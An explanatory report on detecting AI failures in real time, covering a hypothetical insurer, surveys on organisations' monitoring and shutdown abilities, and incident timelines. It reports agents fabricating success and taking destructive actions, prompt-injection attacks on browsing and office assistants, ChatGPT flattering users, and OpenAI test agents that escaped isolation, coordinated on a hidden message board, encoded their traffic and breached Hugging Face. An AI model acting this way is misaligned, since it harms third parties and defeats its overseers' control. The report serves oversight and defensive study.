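# Detecting AI failures while they happen: what firms can see and how alerts are designed

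## What it means to detect an AI failure in real time

Real-time failure detection means watching an AI system while it works, so that a person or a program can notice a mistake and stop the system before the damage spreads. It applies to systems already in service, such as software that approves insurance claims, answers customers or changes records inside a company. Testing before release cannot replace it, because test environments leave out much of what happens in real use and an AI model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give both reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They add that the field has no settled vocabulary yet.

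The example throughout is a made-up insurer whose AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day on claims, about 69 a minute around the clock. Normally the system gets 2% of them wrong, or 2,000 a day, and the insurer has staff to handle the appeals. After a software update at nine one morning, the error rate jumps to 4%, but the system doesn't crash or slow down. At roughly 4,167 decisions an hour, the extra two percentage points add about 83 wrong decisions an hour.

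### Failures, signals and alerts

A failure is an output or action of a deployed AI system that is wrong, harmful or outside its permitted scope, whether or not the software keeps running. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined long runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools. Some runs that counted as solved included irreversible, destructive actions, and some agents had fabricated their success. A definition based only on whether the task was completed would miss these failures.

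The definition of a failure must also be narrow enough that it doesn't count every hesitation. In *ASCon* (2026), a method for tracing failures in groups of cooperating agents, the live detector follows a written instruction to flag an action or intermediate result that conflicts with the task, its constraints or valid earlier information. The instruction excludes runs that are merely unfinished or that explore and later correct themselves. By that standard, a system has failed if it denies a claim while ignoring a document already on file, but not if the claim is still waiting for a missing document.

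A signal is any quantity or event, recorded while the system runs, that may reveal a failure. Examples are the share of claims denied in the past hour and a run of angry phone calls. The detector is the rule or model that uses signals to determine whether to raise an alert. It can be as simple as a fixed limit on the denial rate. An alert is a message requesting immediate action from a named person or program, and the operator is the person who receives it and decides what to do.

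Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines dashboards as summary views of a service's core metrics. An engineer on Google's *SRE Prodcast*, a podcast about running large software services, explains that alerts differ from dashboards mostly in timing. Staff can consult a dashboard whenever they have a question, while an alert has to arrive when something is going wrong and someone can act on it. If the insurer plots its denial rate on a chart that nobody opens until Friday, it is monitoring the rate but will not detect Monday's failure before Friday.

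Ground truth is the correct answer for checking a decision. For an insurance claim, it is roughly what a careful human adjuster with the whole file would have decided. The insurer often learns it weeks later, when a customer appeals, and never learns it if the customer gives up. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes ground truth after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Detectors therefore have to rely on indirect signs and will sometimes be wrong.

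A false alert is one that the detector raises when nothing is wrong. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real failure. If the claims detector raises 20 alerts in a month and 5 of them trace back to real failures, its precision is 25%. A detector with high precision can still miss most failures, because one that raises a single alert in a year has 100% precision if that alert is correct.

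### Five kinds of failure

The familiar kind of failure is an outage, in which the system stops answering or returns errors. Conventional tools handle outages well because, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes, failures in classical software are objective: a crash produces a signal and an aborted transaction returns an error code. In the claims department, the queue backs up and staff notice.

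A wrong output is a bad answer from a system that is running normally. The same paper's list of failures particular to agents includes plans that go wrong while the server returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for a successful request. The insurer's jump from 2% to 4% is also a case of wrong output.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that makes a model less accurate. If repair prices climb all year, a model trained on last year's invoices will treat more and more honest bills as inflated. Its error rate may rise from 2% to 4% over the twelve months with no noticeable change from one hour to the next.

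An action is unauthorised if the system isn't permitted to take it, even when the result is good. If the claims system may recommend payments above $10,000 but not issue them, then a $12,000 payment to a customer who deserved it is still a failure. Such actions can be hard to spot when each step is examined separately. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* discusses an entrepreneur who authorised an agent from the coding company Replit to build a database. He gave permission for the whole task, but the agent decided on one operation at a time, and each was plausible by itself.

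Attackers can also provoke failures. A common method is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model will read and follow as an instruction. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe an instruction hidden in a web page that directed Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email. A claimant might similarly hide an instruction in white text in a repair bill. The resulting failure can look like any of the other four kinds, but an attacker can study the detector and change tactics.

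The NIST report sorts monitoring into six categories, four of which roughly match this list. Operational monitoring covers outages, functionality monitoring covers wrong outputs and drift, security monitoring covers attacks, and compliance monitoring covers many unauthorised actions. The other two, human factors and large-scale impacts, concern how people interact with a system and how it affects society. Much of this emerges slowly and suits periodic study better than alerts.

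### From the first wrong decision to the halt

The time between a failure and the system stopping has five parts. The table shows each part for the insurer's failure. The minutes are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Part | What happens at the insurer | Minutes | Extra wrong decisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal appears | Enough odd denials accumulate to move the hourly denial rate | 40 | 56 |
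| The detector fires | The rate stays above its limit long enough to trigger the rule | 20 | 83 |
| The alert arrives | A message reaches the operator's phone | 1 | 85 |
| The operator understands it | She rules out a storm or a holiday as the cause | 25 | 119 |
| The system stops | She switches claims to human adjusters | 4 | 125 |

The detection delay, meaning the time from the start of a failure to the first alert about it, takes up the first two parts, an hour in this case. The whole sequence takes 90 minutes, and the damage follows from a simple approximation:

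damage ≈ harm rate × total time from failure to halt

In this case, the harm is 83 extra wrong decisions an hour for an hour and a half, or about 125 in total. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, an article for Google's cloud customers, shows the same relation in a graph where users' happiness falls for as long as an incident lasts. The slope of the line is the harm rate. A firm can reduce the total harm by shortening the incident or lowering the rate. If the insurer had released its update to a tenth of claims first, the same 90 minutes would have produced about 12 extra errors, although the smaller sample would also have made the jump harder to see.

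The measured length of an incident depends on when the clock starts. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* counts time to detect from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. *Incident Metrics*, from the handbook of the software company GitLab, measures recovery time from when customers were first affected and sets a target of under 30 minutes. An insurer that started counting at the alert would report a 30-minute incident and leave out the preceding hour, when two thirds of the extra errors occurred.

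That first hour is also the part most likely to take longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent's early bad decision may have consequences that become visible only many steps later. If the insurer's only useful signal were complaints that took five days to arrive, its AI would make 10,000 extra wrong decisions before anything else in the table happened. By comparison, training the operator to understand an alert in 5 minutes instead of 25 would prevent 28 wrong decisions.

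An operator needs to understand only enough to justify halting a run, and she can investigate the full cause afterward. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) separates the live question of whether a run is going wrong from the later question of which agent and which step caused the failure. The later question is much harder to answer, and the paper cites a result of 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step.

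The formula assumes a steady rate of harm, but real failures often don't have one. Errors can compound, so that the tenth hour does more harm than the first. A single action, such as emailing a customer's medical file to a stranger, does most of its harm at once. Averages over many incidents hide these differences. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that figures such as mean time to recovery are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. A record of each part of each incident is more useful than one yearly mean.

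### How fast is fast enough

Detection can reasonably be called "real time" if it leads to a halt before the harm becomes irreversible. No fixed number of seconds defines the term. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question.

How long an action can be undone varies widely, and the amount of money involved is a poor guide to it. TinyFish's *What Rollback Doesn't Return*, a vendor's newsletter, compares an airline ticket costing thousands, which the buyer may have a full day to cancel, with a free Gmail message, which the sender can recall for at most 30 seconds.

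Whether the insurer can catch a failure in time depends on how soon money leaves after a payment is approved. If the system approves payments during the day and the bank transfers them at 6 p.m., an update that goes wrong at 9 a.m. leaves nine hours, so a 90-minute response is fast enough to hold back the bad payments. If the money leaves within seconds of each approval, no operator can act quickly enough, and the insurer would need a blocking check, which must pass before an action takes effect. Wrong denials fall between these cases because the insurer can reverse them weeks later, but the customer goes without the money until then.

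AI failures are most dangerous when the actions can't be undone and the mistakes are slow to be discovered. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an essay from Columbia University's engineering school, Kaffes writes that agents take actions that may not be reversible, and that a mistake might take hours or days to notice.

### When a weekly review will do

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in September 2025, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a human. Live detection is expensive, and many systems can do without it. Thirteen people from universities, companies and civil-society groups wrote the paper to help decide which agents warrant it. They focus on agents that act on their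 own over several steps, because errors there compound. A related Partnership on AI post, *Agents of Change*, contrasts a chatbot that lists the wrong restaurants with an agent that has already booked one.

The framework is based on the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do).

| Factor | Stronger case for live detection | Weaker case |
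|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; legal liability; effects on health or safety | Drafting a short biography, scheduling, summarising |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleted or overwritten data, sent messages | Work in a test environment; outside services that allow some reversal |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines its own tools; keeps memory between sessions; plans at length | Predefined tools and a set workflow; limited memory |

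The claims system needs live detection. The stakes are high because it handles financial and perhaps medical data in a regulated business, and its payments are hard to reverse. If it follows a set workflow, its affordances are modest, which limits the ways it can go wrong but doesn't prevent the 83 extra errors an hour. Suppose the insurer also uses a model to summarise closed claims for internal files. The stakes are low, staff can rewrite a bad summary, and the model doesn't interact with other software, so it is enough for someone to read a sample every week.

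How quickly a failure needs to be detected depends on the kind of failure as well as the system. If the insurer relied only on a weekly review, the sudden jump could run for seven days and produce 14,000 extra wrong decisions. If the same rise came as steady drift over a year, it would produce about 135 extra wrong decisions in the first week. Even if a reviewer needed eight weeks to be sure of the trend, the total would be about 8,600, still fewer than the jump causes in one week. The insurer can therefore use live detection for sudden changes and a slower review for drift.

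Partnership on AI offers the factors as a guide to judgement, with illustrative examples but no scores, so two teams could rank the same agent differently. The reversibility column is also less precise than the airline ticket example suggests. A payment may become final in a second or stay reversible for a day, and detection has to happen within that window. Partnership on AI argues partly by analogy with safety-critical industries, where failure detection has reduced harm. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

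How strongly to react is even less settled. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the question of when a monitor should trigger a warning, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown as an open problem. It suggests that thresholds could outperform fixed ones if they adapted to the importance of the task, the reversibility of the action and the risk built up during a session, but this is a research proposal rather than a finding.

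Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, and Nguyen say that firms currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They want firms to put risk first and watch an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications far more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. In response to the objection that firms should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them, they say that restrictions help, but only against failures that someone predicted. A $10,000 cap on automatic payments would limit the insurer's loss on any one claim, but the update would keep producing wrong decisions below the cap until somebody noticed.

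## How many organisations say they can detect and stop AI failures

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between 23% and 94% of organisations said they could see what their AI systems were doing, depending mostly on the question asked. Fewer said they had tested a way to stop or reverse a failure, with 12% in one survey and 30% in another. Most of this research comes from companies that sell monitoring, recovery tools, advice or training. All of it relies on what people said about their own organisations, and none of the surveys measured how long it took to detect a failure.

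### Who ran the surveys

The largest survey specifically about monitoring is Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), for which Oxford Economics, a research firm, surveyed 2,050 people who run or build IT systems. Splunk (2026), the Cisco company behind the report, sells a tool that tracks drift, bias and hallucinations (made-up statements presented as fact). Monte Carlo (2026) sells software for observability, which means recording enough about a running system to work out what it is doing. It surveyed 95 engineering leaders and 165 "builders", its term for the engineers and technical leads who make and run AI agents. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) gives the company's longer account of the results.

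Rubrik, whose software restores data and undoes agents' mistakes, was involved in two surveys. It supported *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a survey of 804 executives by Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist Group. Its research team, Rubrik Zero Labs (2026), surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports the second survey's result on visibility.

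ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors, security staff and privacy specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed IT and business leaders for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report. The AI governance company Pacific AI released Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025). LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran a survey in late 2025 that TinyFish cites in its newsletter.

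The table sorts the results by the ability they concern and follows the wording of the published accounts.

| Ability | Survey | Respondents and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Cisco | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, 10 countries, February–March 2026 | Effective at visibility into AI hallucinations | 58% |
| Seeing | Cisco | Same | Very effective at monitoring AI model quality | 35% |
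| Seeing | Monte Carlo | 165 builders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees, early 2026 | Discover issues through customer complaints | 52% |
| Seeing | Economist Enterprise | 804 executives at firms with revenue of $500 million or more, 9 countries, December 2025–January 2026 | Lack full visibility into their agents | Two-thirds |
| Seeing | Rubrik Zero Labs, in Security MEA | 1,625 IT and security leaders, published April 2026 | Full visibility into the agents in their environments | 23% |
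| Seeing | Gradient Flow for Pacific AI | Organisations of all sizes, 2025 | Monitor production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse | 48% |
| Seeing | LangChain, in TinyFish | Teams with agents in production, November–December 2025 | Have adopted observability | 94% |
| Tracing | Monte Carlo | 165 builders, as above | Systems easily traceable end to end | 47% |
| Tracing | ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology staff, published March 2026 | High confidence that they could investigate and explain a serious incident | 43% |
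| Halting | ISACA | Same | Do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% |
| Halting | ISACA | Same poll | Have a documented, regularly tested process for shutdown or override | 12% |
| Halting | Sekuj | Monte Carlo's builders who deployed agents faster than their teams were ready for | Cannot disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes | 36% |
| Halting | Economist Enterprise | 804 executives, as above | Robust, fully tested rollback | 30% |
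| All three | Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders, 24 countries, published January 2026 | Mature governance model for AI agents | 21% |

### Seeing a failure

In Cisco's survey, 85% of respondents say visibility into hallucinations is important, and 58% say they are effective at it. Fewer, 35%, make the stronger claim that they are very effective at monitoring the quality of AI models.

Another answer in the same survey casts some doubt on the 58%. Fifty-six percent of respondents say they cannot measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. The two shares add up to 114%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents, or about 290 people, said they were effective at seeing hallucinations but could not measure response quality. They could have answered both questions honestly, since quality includes tone and relevance as well as truth. But a team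 that doesn't measure its system's responses has little basis for judging how many hallucinations it misses.

The two surveys that used "full visibility", the most demanding standard in the table, produced the lowest figures for seeing failures. A firm that monitors 39 of its 40 agents doesn't meet that standard. If the insurer monitored its claims system closely but had lost track of a model that another department uses to draft letters, it would count among the two-thirds without full visibility, although it might catch the nine o'clock failure within minutes.

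LangChain's 94% figure has the opposite weakness, because a team can adopt observability without checking whether its agent's work is any good. Only 52% of the same teams formally evaluate their agents by systematically testing the outputs, so at least 42% record what their agents do without formally evaluating it. At the insurer, a complete log of 100,000 decisions would include every wrong denial, but each would look like a correct one.

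An organisation can answer most of these questions favourably and still miss a failure. The insurer could truthfully claim to monitor, trace and halt its system if it had a chart of the denial rate, full logs and staff who know how to send claims to human adjusters. But without an alert, it may still first learn of the bad update from a customer.

Large firms commonly learn of AI failures from customers. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of builders said they learn of issues from customer complaints and 42% through manual engineering effort. Sekuj writes that builders are more likely to find out in these ways than through automated detection, but gives no figure for automated detection. If respondents could choose only one answer, it accounts for at most the remaining 6%. If they could choose several, it could be far more common, and a firm whose detectors usually work might still hear of some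 problems from customers. The survey doesn't show how often a complaint is the first sign of a problem.

Pacific AI's figure is closer to the ordinary meaning of monitoring. Its survey found that 48% of organisations monitor their production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, but only 9% of small companies do. But only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into production, and an organisation with no system in service has nothing to monitor. Part of the difference between large and small companies may come from how many of them use AI at all.

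Few firms say they see everything their AI agents do, but roughly half say they do some monitoring or are effective at spotting a particular kind of error. The common claim that few firms can see their AI systems fail is therefore too broad. It is not known how many would notice a given failure before the harm became irreversible.

Deloitte's 21% cannot fill that gap, although people sometimes cite it as evidence on monitoring. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* presents it alongside the 48% in a discussion of drift. Deloitte asked about mature governance of agents, and its examples of such governance include rules on which decisions need human approval, live monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails. A company with excellent live monitoring but vague approval rules might not call its governance mature.

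### Tracing the cause and knowing whose job it is

Once someone notices a problem, staff need to find out which part of the system caused it. In Monte Carlo's survey, 47% of builders say their systems are easily traceable from end to end. Most of the rest piece together several tools and logs or spend considerable manual effort. The most commonly named blind spot, at 62%, is the agent's behaviour, including its tool use and exchanges with other agents.

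ISACA asked different people a different question and got a similar result. In its survey, 43% of respondents had high confidence in their organisation's ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or none. Among 681 European respondents, 42% expressed confidence and 11% were completely confident, according to ISACA's regional release.

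These questions are more about investigating a failure than stopping it, because an operator can halt a system before anyone knows the full cause. Poor tracing causes problems later, when the insurer's staff have to find all 125 affected customers and decide whether the system is safe to switch back on. It can also delay the halt if nobody will stop a profitable system without an explanation.

Published totals also don't show how many firms can both trace and halt their AI systems. Among Monte Carlo's builders, 47% have easily traceable systems and 52% say their agents have automated rollbacks or kill switches, which shut a system off at once. The share with both could be anywhere from almost none to 47%. A firm needs to see a failure, stop it and work out what happened, but the published figures don't show how many can do all three.

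Organisations often haven't settled who is responsible for monitoring AI. In Cisco's survey, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, 38% of respondents said their organisation has no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI is that another team is responsible for it. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* describes an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. At the insurer, the engineers who installed the update, the data scientists who built the model and the claims managers who handle appeals could each leave the rise in denials to the others.

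ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). A fifth of respondents didn't know. An executive responsible for harm is rarely the person watching for it, so a firm may have decided who is responsible and still have nobody to receive an alert.

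Monte Carlo reports better results where engineers and leaders share accountability. In those organisations, 39% of builders had discovered an agent with access to data or systems it wasn't supposed to have, and 22% expected to rebuild much of what they had deployed. Where engineering alone was accountable, the figures were 63% and 70%. Shared accountability may not be the cause, since more careful firms might both share it and deploy more slowly.

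The figures need some caution because Sekuj gives the same pair, 63% and 70%, for builders whose organisations deployed agents too quickly and for builders whose engineering teams are solely accountable. The two groups may overlap heavily, or the match may be a coincidence or a mistake in the write-up.

### Stopping the system

In ISACA's survey, 56% of respondents don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believe they could do it within an hour, and 7% say it would take longer. Among those who gave a time, about four in five chose an hour or less. The 56% measures what respondents know, though it is often read as the share of firms that can't stop their systems. A privacy specialist may not know how to switch off a firm's claims system even if an engineer there could do it in a minute.

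Not knowing is still a weakness if the person who spots the failure can't find that engineer. ISACA also found that 39% of respondents don't know whether their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Only 12% say it has one and tests it regularly. The poll covers both organisations that let AI make decisions and organisations where staff only use public chatbots. The second group has less to shut down, so some organisations without a regularly tested process may face little risk.

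Economist Enterprise surveyed only executives whose companies have agents in operation, so its finding that 30% have tested rollback is more relevant to firms like the insurer. However, rollback differs from shutdown. Halting the claims system at 10.30 prevents further wrong denials, but reversing the 125 already made requires rollback. Even among these large companies, 43% said their recovery processes don't cover every agent or type of incident. Almost all (95%) have targets for recovery time, but nearly half of those targets are informal or loosely defined.

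Written plans are more common than tested ones. MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025) reports that 54% of organisations have an incident response playbook specific to AI. A playbook might list whom to call without giving staff the means to stop the system. The 54% can only be roughly compared with ISACA's 12%, since the surveys reached different people, but the low figures for tested shutdown and tested rollback both suggest that few organisations rehearse.

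Monte Carlo's 36% comes from a narrower group than it first appears. The press release sentence that 36% "cannot disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes" does not itself limit the figure to any group, but Sekuj attributes it to builders who said their organisation deployed agents faster than their teams were prepared to support. Of all respondents, 64% said this. If builders said so at the same rate, the group has about 106 people, and the 36% represents about 38 of them.

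The time limits in these questions matter as much as the percentages. The insurer's operator needed four minutes to move claims to human adjusters. Had that step taken an hour, the insurer would still have been among ISACA's faster respondents, but the incident would have lasted 146 minutes instead of 90 and produced about 203 extra wrong decisions instead of 125. In Europe, where ISACA published results for a shorter limit, 21% of respondents said they could halt a system within half an hour and 59% didn't know.

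In ISACA's survey, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said people intervene only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. Prior approval is hard to sustain at high volume. If an adjuster needed two minutes for each claim, checking 100,000 claims a day would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. A system of that size has to rely on later review or alerts for most of its decisions.

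### How far to trust the answers

Several sponsors sell what their surveys found to be lacking. Splunk sells a way to track hallucinations, and its survey found that many teams can't track them effectively. Rubrik sells software that undoes agents' actions, and the study it supported found that most firms lack tested rollback. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, which it promotes in the same releases as its results. In March 2026, about a month before publishing its survey, Monte Carlo advertised its product as the only one on the market to bring context, performance, behaviour and outputs together. High figures can also help a vendor. LangChain sells tracing software, and 94% adoption makes such software look standard.

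None of this shows that the sponsors invented or altered their results. They more likely influenced the choice of questions and which answers made the headline. The same Cisco data could support an announcement that most IT teams say they can see hallucinations.

Answers also vary with the respondent's role. Monte Carlo emphasises that leaders have a rosier view than builders: 62% of leaders but 52% of builders say their organisation equips agents with automated rollbacks or kill switches. Leaders are also more likely to report post-incident reviews (69% against 62%), formal service targets (62% against 54%) and documented criteria for when an agent is ready to deploy (58% against 46%).

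These gaps are less certain than the company suggests by calling them significant. If the 95 leaders and 165 builders were random samples, the margin of error on each difference would be about 12 points. The differences range from 7 to 12 points, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance by itself. All four are in the same direction, which gives the pattern some support, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results because people who are optimistic about one control may well be optimistic about the others.

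Monte Carlo says senior leaders have the highest confidence in their visibility, but it supports this with the 82% who say they have clear authority to intervene. Having that authority doesn't mean they would notice a failure. Half of these leaders had already discovered an agent accessing data or systems they didn't know about.

Self-reported visibility is biased because respondents can't count agents they have never heard of. Rubrik Zero Labs considered its own figure of 23% a likely overestimate, according to Security MEA. The executives in the Economist Enterprise study implied a higher share, about a third. The difference might arise because executives are further from the systems, but the two studies also covered different firms.

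Results also depend on which organisations are counted as using AI. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) concentrates on 95 leaders with AI in production, about 5% of the full sample, which TinyFish gives as 1,837. By contrast, 46% of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey work with agents in full production, and Economist Enterprise excluded anyone without agents in operation. A percentage of all companies can differ greatly from a percentage of companies with live agents, even when both are correct.

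Some figures also change as people repeat them:

- Cisco wrote that 58% claim to be effective at having visibility into hallucinations. In Help Net Security's account, 58% say they can "reliably catch" them, which is still a self-report but a stronger one.
- Rubrik's chief transformation officer, Kavitha Mariappan, said in the Economist Enterprise release that two-thirds of organisations can't tell what their agents did five minutes ago. The survey found that two-thirds lack full visibility, so many of them may know what most of their agents did.
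- IoT For All's *Tips for Responsible AI* states that 48% of organisations don't monitor their AI, when 48% is the share that do. It then says the number "drops" to 9% among small firms, which would make small firms the best monitors.

A headline finding of Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026), the Cisco survey under its original title, is that 86% of respondents report faster detection because of AI agents. These agents help staff find faults in IT systems, so the result doesn't mean that 86% of firms have become faster at detecting mistakes made by AI.

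### Evidence from records

Incident records would avoid some of the problems with opinion surveys but introduce others. *AI Governance Doesn't End at Deployment*, a post on the user forum of the software company Pega, cites an analysis of AI incidents in which 77.1% lacked evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. That figure can't be read as the share of all organisations that fail to monitor. The analysis began with incidents, so it leaves out systems whose monitors caught a problem before anyone reported harm, and an incident file that doesn't mention monitoring may be incomplete.

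Research without a commercial sponsor doesn't necessarily provide the missing percentage either. The NIST report on monitoring deployed AI drew on workshops and published papers instead of a representative sample of firms, so it can show which difficulties practitioners share but not how many organisations have overcome them.

Counting reported failures is no substitute, because the count depends on detection. Economist Enterprise found that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent, and 63% of Monte Carlo's fast-deploying builders had discovered an agent with access they didn't know about. A firm that watches its agents closely will find more of these problems. If the insurer installed a good detector, its recorded failures would rise even if its AI made no more mistakes. To separate better detection from more frequent mistakes, staff could run a drill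 in which they plant a known number of errors and count how many the detector catches.

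## How long real failures went unnoticed

Recent AI failures have lasted from about two hours to more than six weeks before the company responsible recognised or stopped them. In most of the well-documented cases, there was some sign of trouble much earlier, whether user complaints, an alert from a monitoring tool, or an employee seeing an agent do something odd.

The table lists the cases with the most complete dates. "Discovery" is when a company recognised that something was wrong, which can be well before it knew the cause.

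| Case | Began | What first revealed it | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face's systems | July 11, 2026 | Security signals | Hugging Face | Between a few hours and 2.4 days | Access cut on July 13 |
| The same attack, from OpenAI's side | July 11, 2026 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then stolen credentials | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days | Attack already over; OpenAI began stopping test runs 5.6 hours after the alert |
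| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Complaints | Users | About 3 weeks to an investigation | Fix on September 4, last platform on September 18 |
| Claude Code set to think less | March 4, 2026 | Complaints | Users | Soon after the change | Reversed after 34 days |
| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Complaints | Users | Over a week to confirm the cause | Fixed after 15 days |
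| Claude Code told to be brief | April 16, 2026 | A broader set of tests | Anthropic | Up to 4 days | Reversed at once |
| ChatGPT flattering its users | April 24–25, 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | Users and OpenAI staff | 2 to 3 days | Rollback took about a day |
| Knight Capital's faulty trades | August 1, 2012 | Automated emails before trading opened | Nobody acted on the emails | Warning came 89 minutes before trading | About 45 minutes of trading |

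### Three causes of delay

A firm can be slow to stop a failure because it has no signal of the failure, because the signal raises no alert, or because nobody acts on the alert.

Suppose the insurer's faulty update denies the wrong claims without changing the total number of denials. If the insurer records only the denial rate, it has no signal. If the rate rises but is shown only on the chart that nobody opens until Friday, there is a signal but no alert. If the operator receives an alert at ten o'clock, attributes the rise to a storm and goes back to other work, the delay from then on is a failure to act.

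Each cause needs a different remedy. The insurer would have to measure something new in the first case and write a rule for an existing measurement in the second. Neither would help an operator who already had the alert and misjudged it. An incident can involve more than one cause, so it makes more sense to classify each stretch of delay than the incident as a whole.

### What Hugging Face noticed

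In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for help with the test. Although this happened in a test rather than in a deployed product, it harmed an operating company.

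METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits software that uses language models to sort security signals and says that a combination of signals flagged the attack. The agents first extracted data from one of its production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own reconstruction, puts their last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security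 team had cut network access. The agents were therefore inside for about 58 hours.

It is unclear how much of that was detection delay. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. Hugging Face's post, published on Thursday, July 16, places the detection and the response "earlier this week". Both accounts could be right if software flagged the attack on Saturday and people dealt with it on Monday.

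The known facts about the alert fit that reading. noze and Miggo, a security vendor, agree that Hugging Face's tools picked up signs of the attack but gave them too low a priority. noze says nothing connected the separate signs while the attack was under way, whereas Miggo says the tools did connect them and only the priority was wrong. Either way, Hugging Face had a signal but no effective alert for at least part of the weekend. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

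Some of the evidence was also hard to read because the agents had encoded their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents, although some of its staff had seen related behaviour weeks before. The dates below come from OpenAI's report. Artifactory is the server that supplied the agents with software packages, which they had also started using to post messages to each other.

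| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board's significance was still not apparent to incident-response leaders in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
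| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory failed | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |
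| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

Employees saw the behaviour in May, but no alert followed, and the people responsible for incidents did not recognise it as an incident. The breach of Hugging Face came 46 days after that observation.

The June 27 alert reached responders two weeks before the breach. They correctly found that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and to move through the network, but they judged that the run could continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision. The responders needed either a rule that this kind of behaviour must end a run or a stronger sense of how serious it was.

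After the July 5 alert, OpenAI responded mainly to the damage to the server. It removed the access the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. The agents were back on the internet on July 8. The next alert in OpenAI's timeline came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

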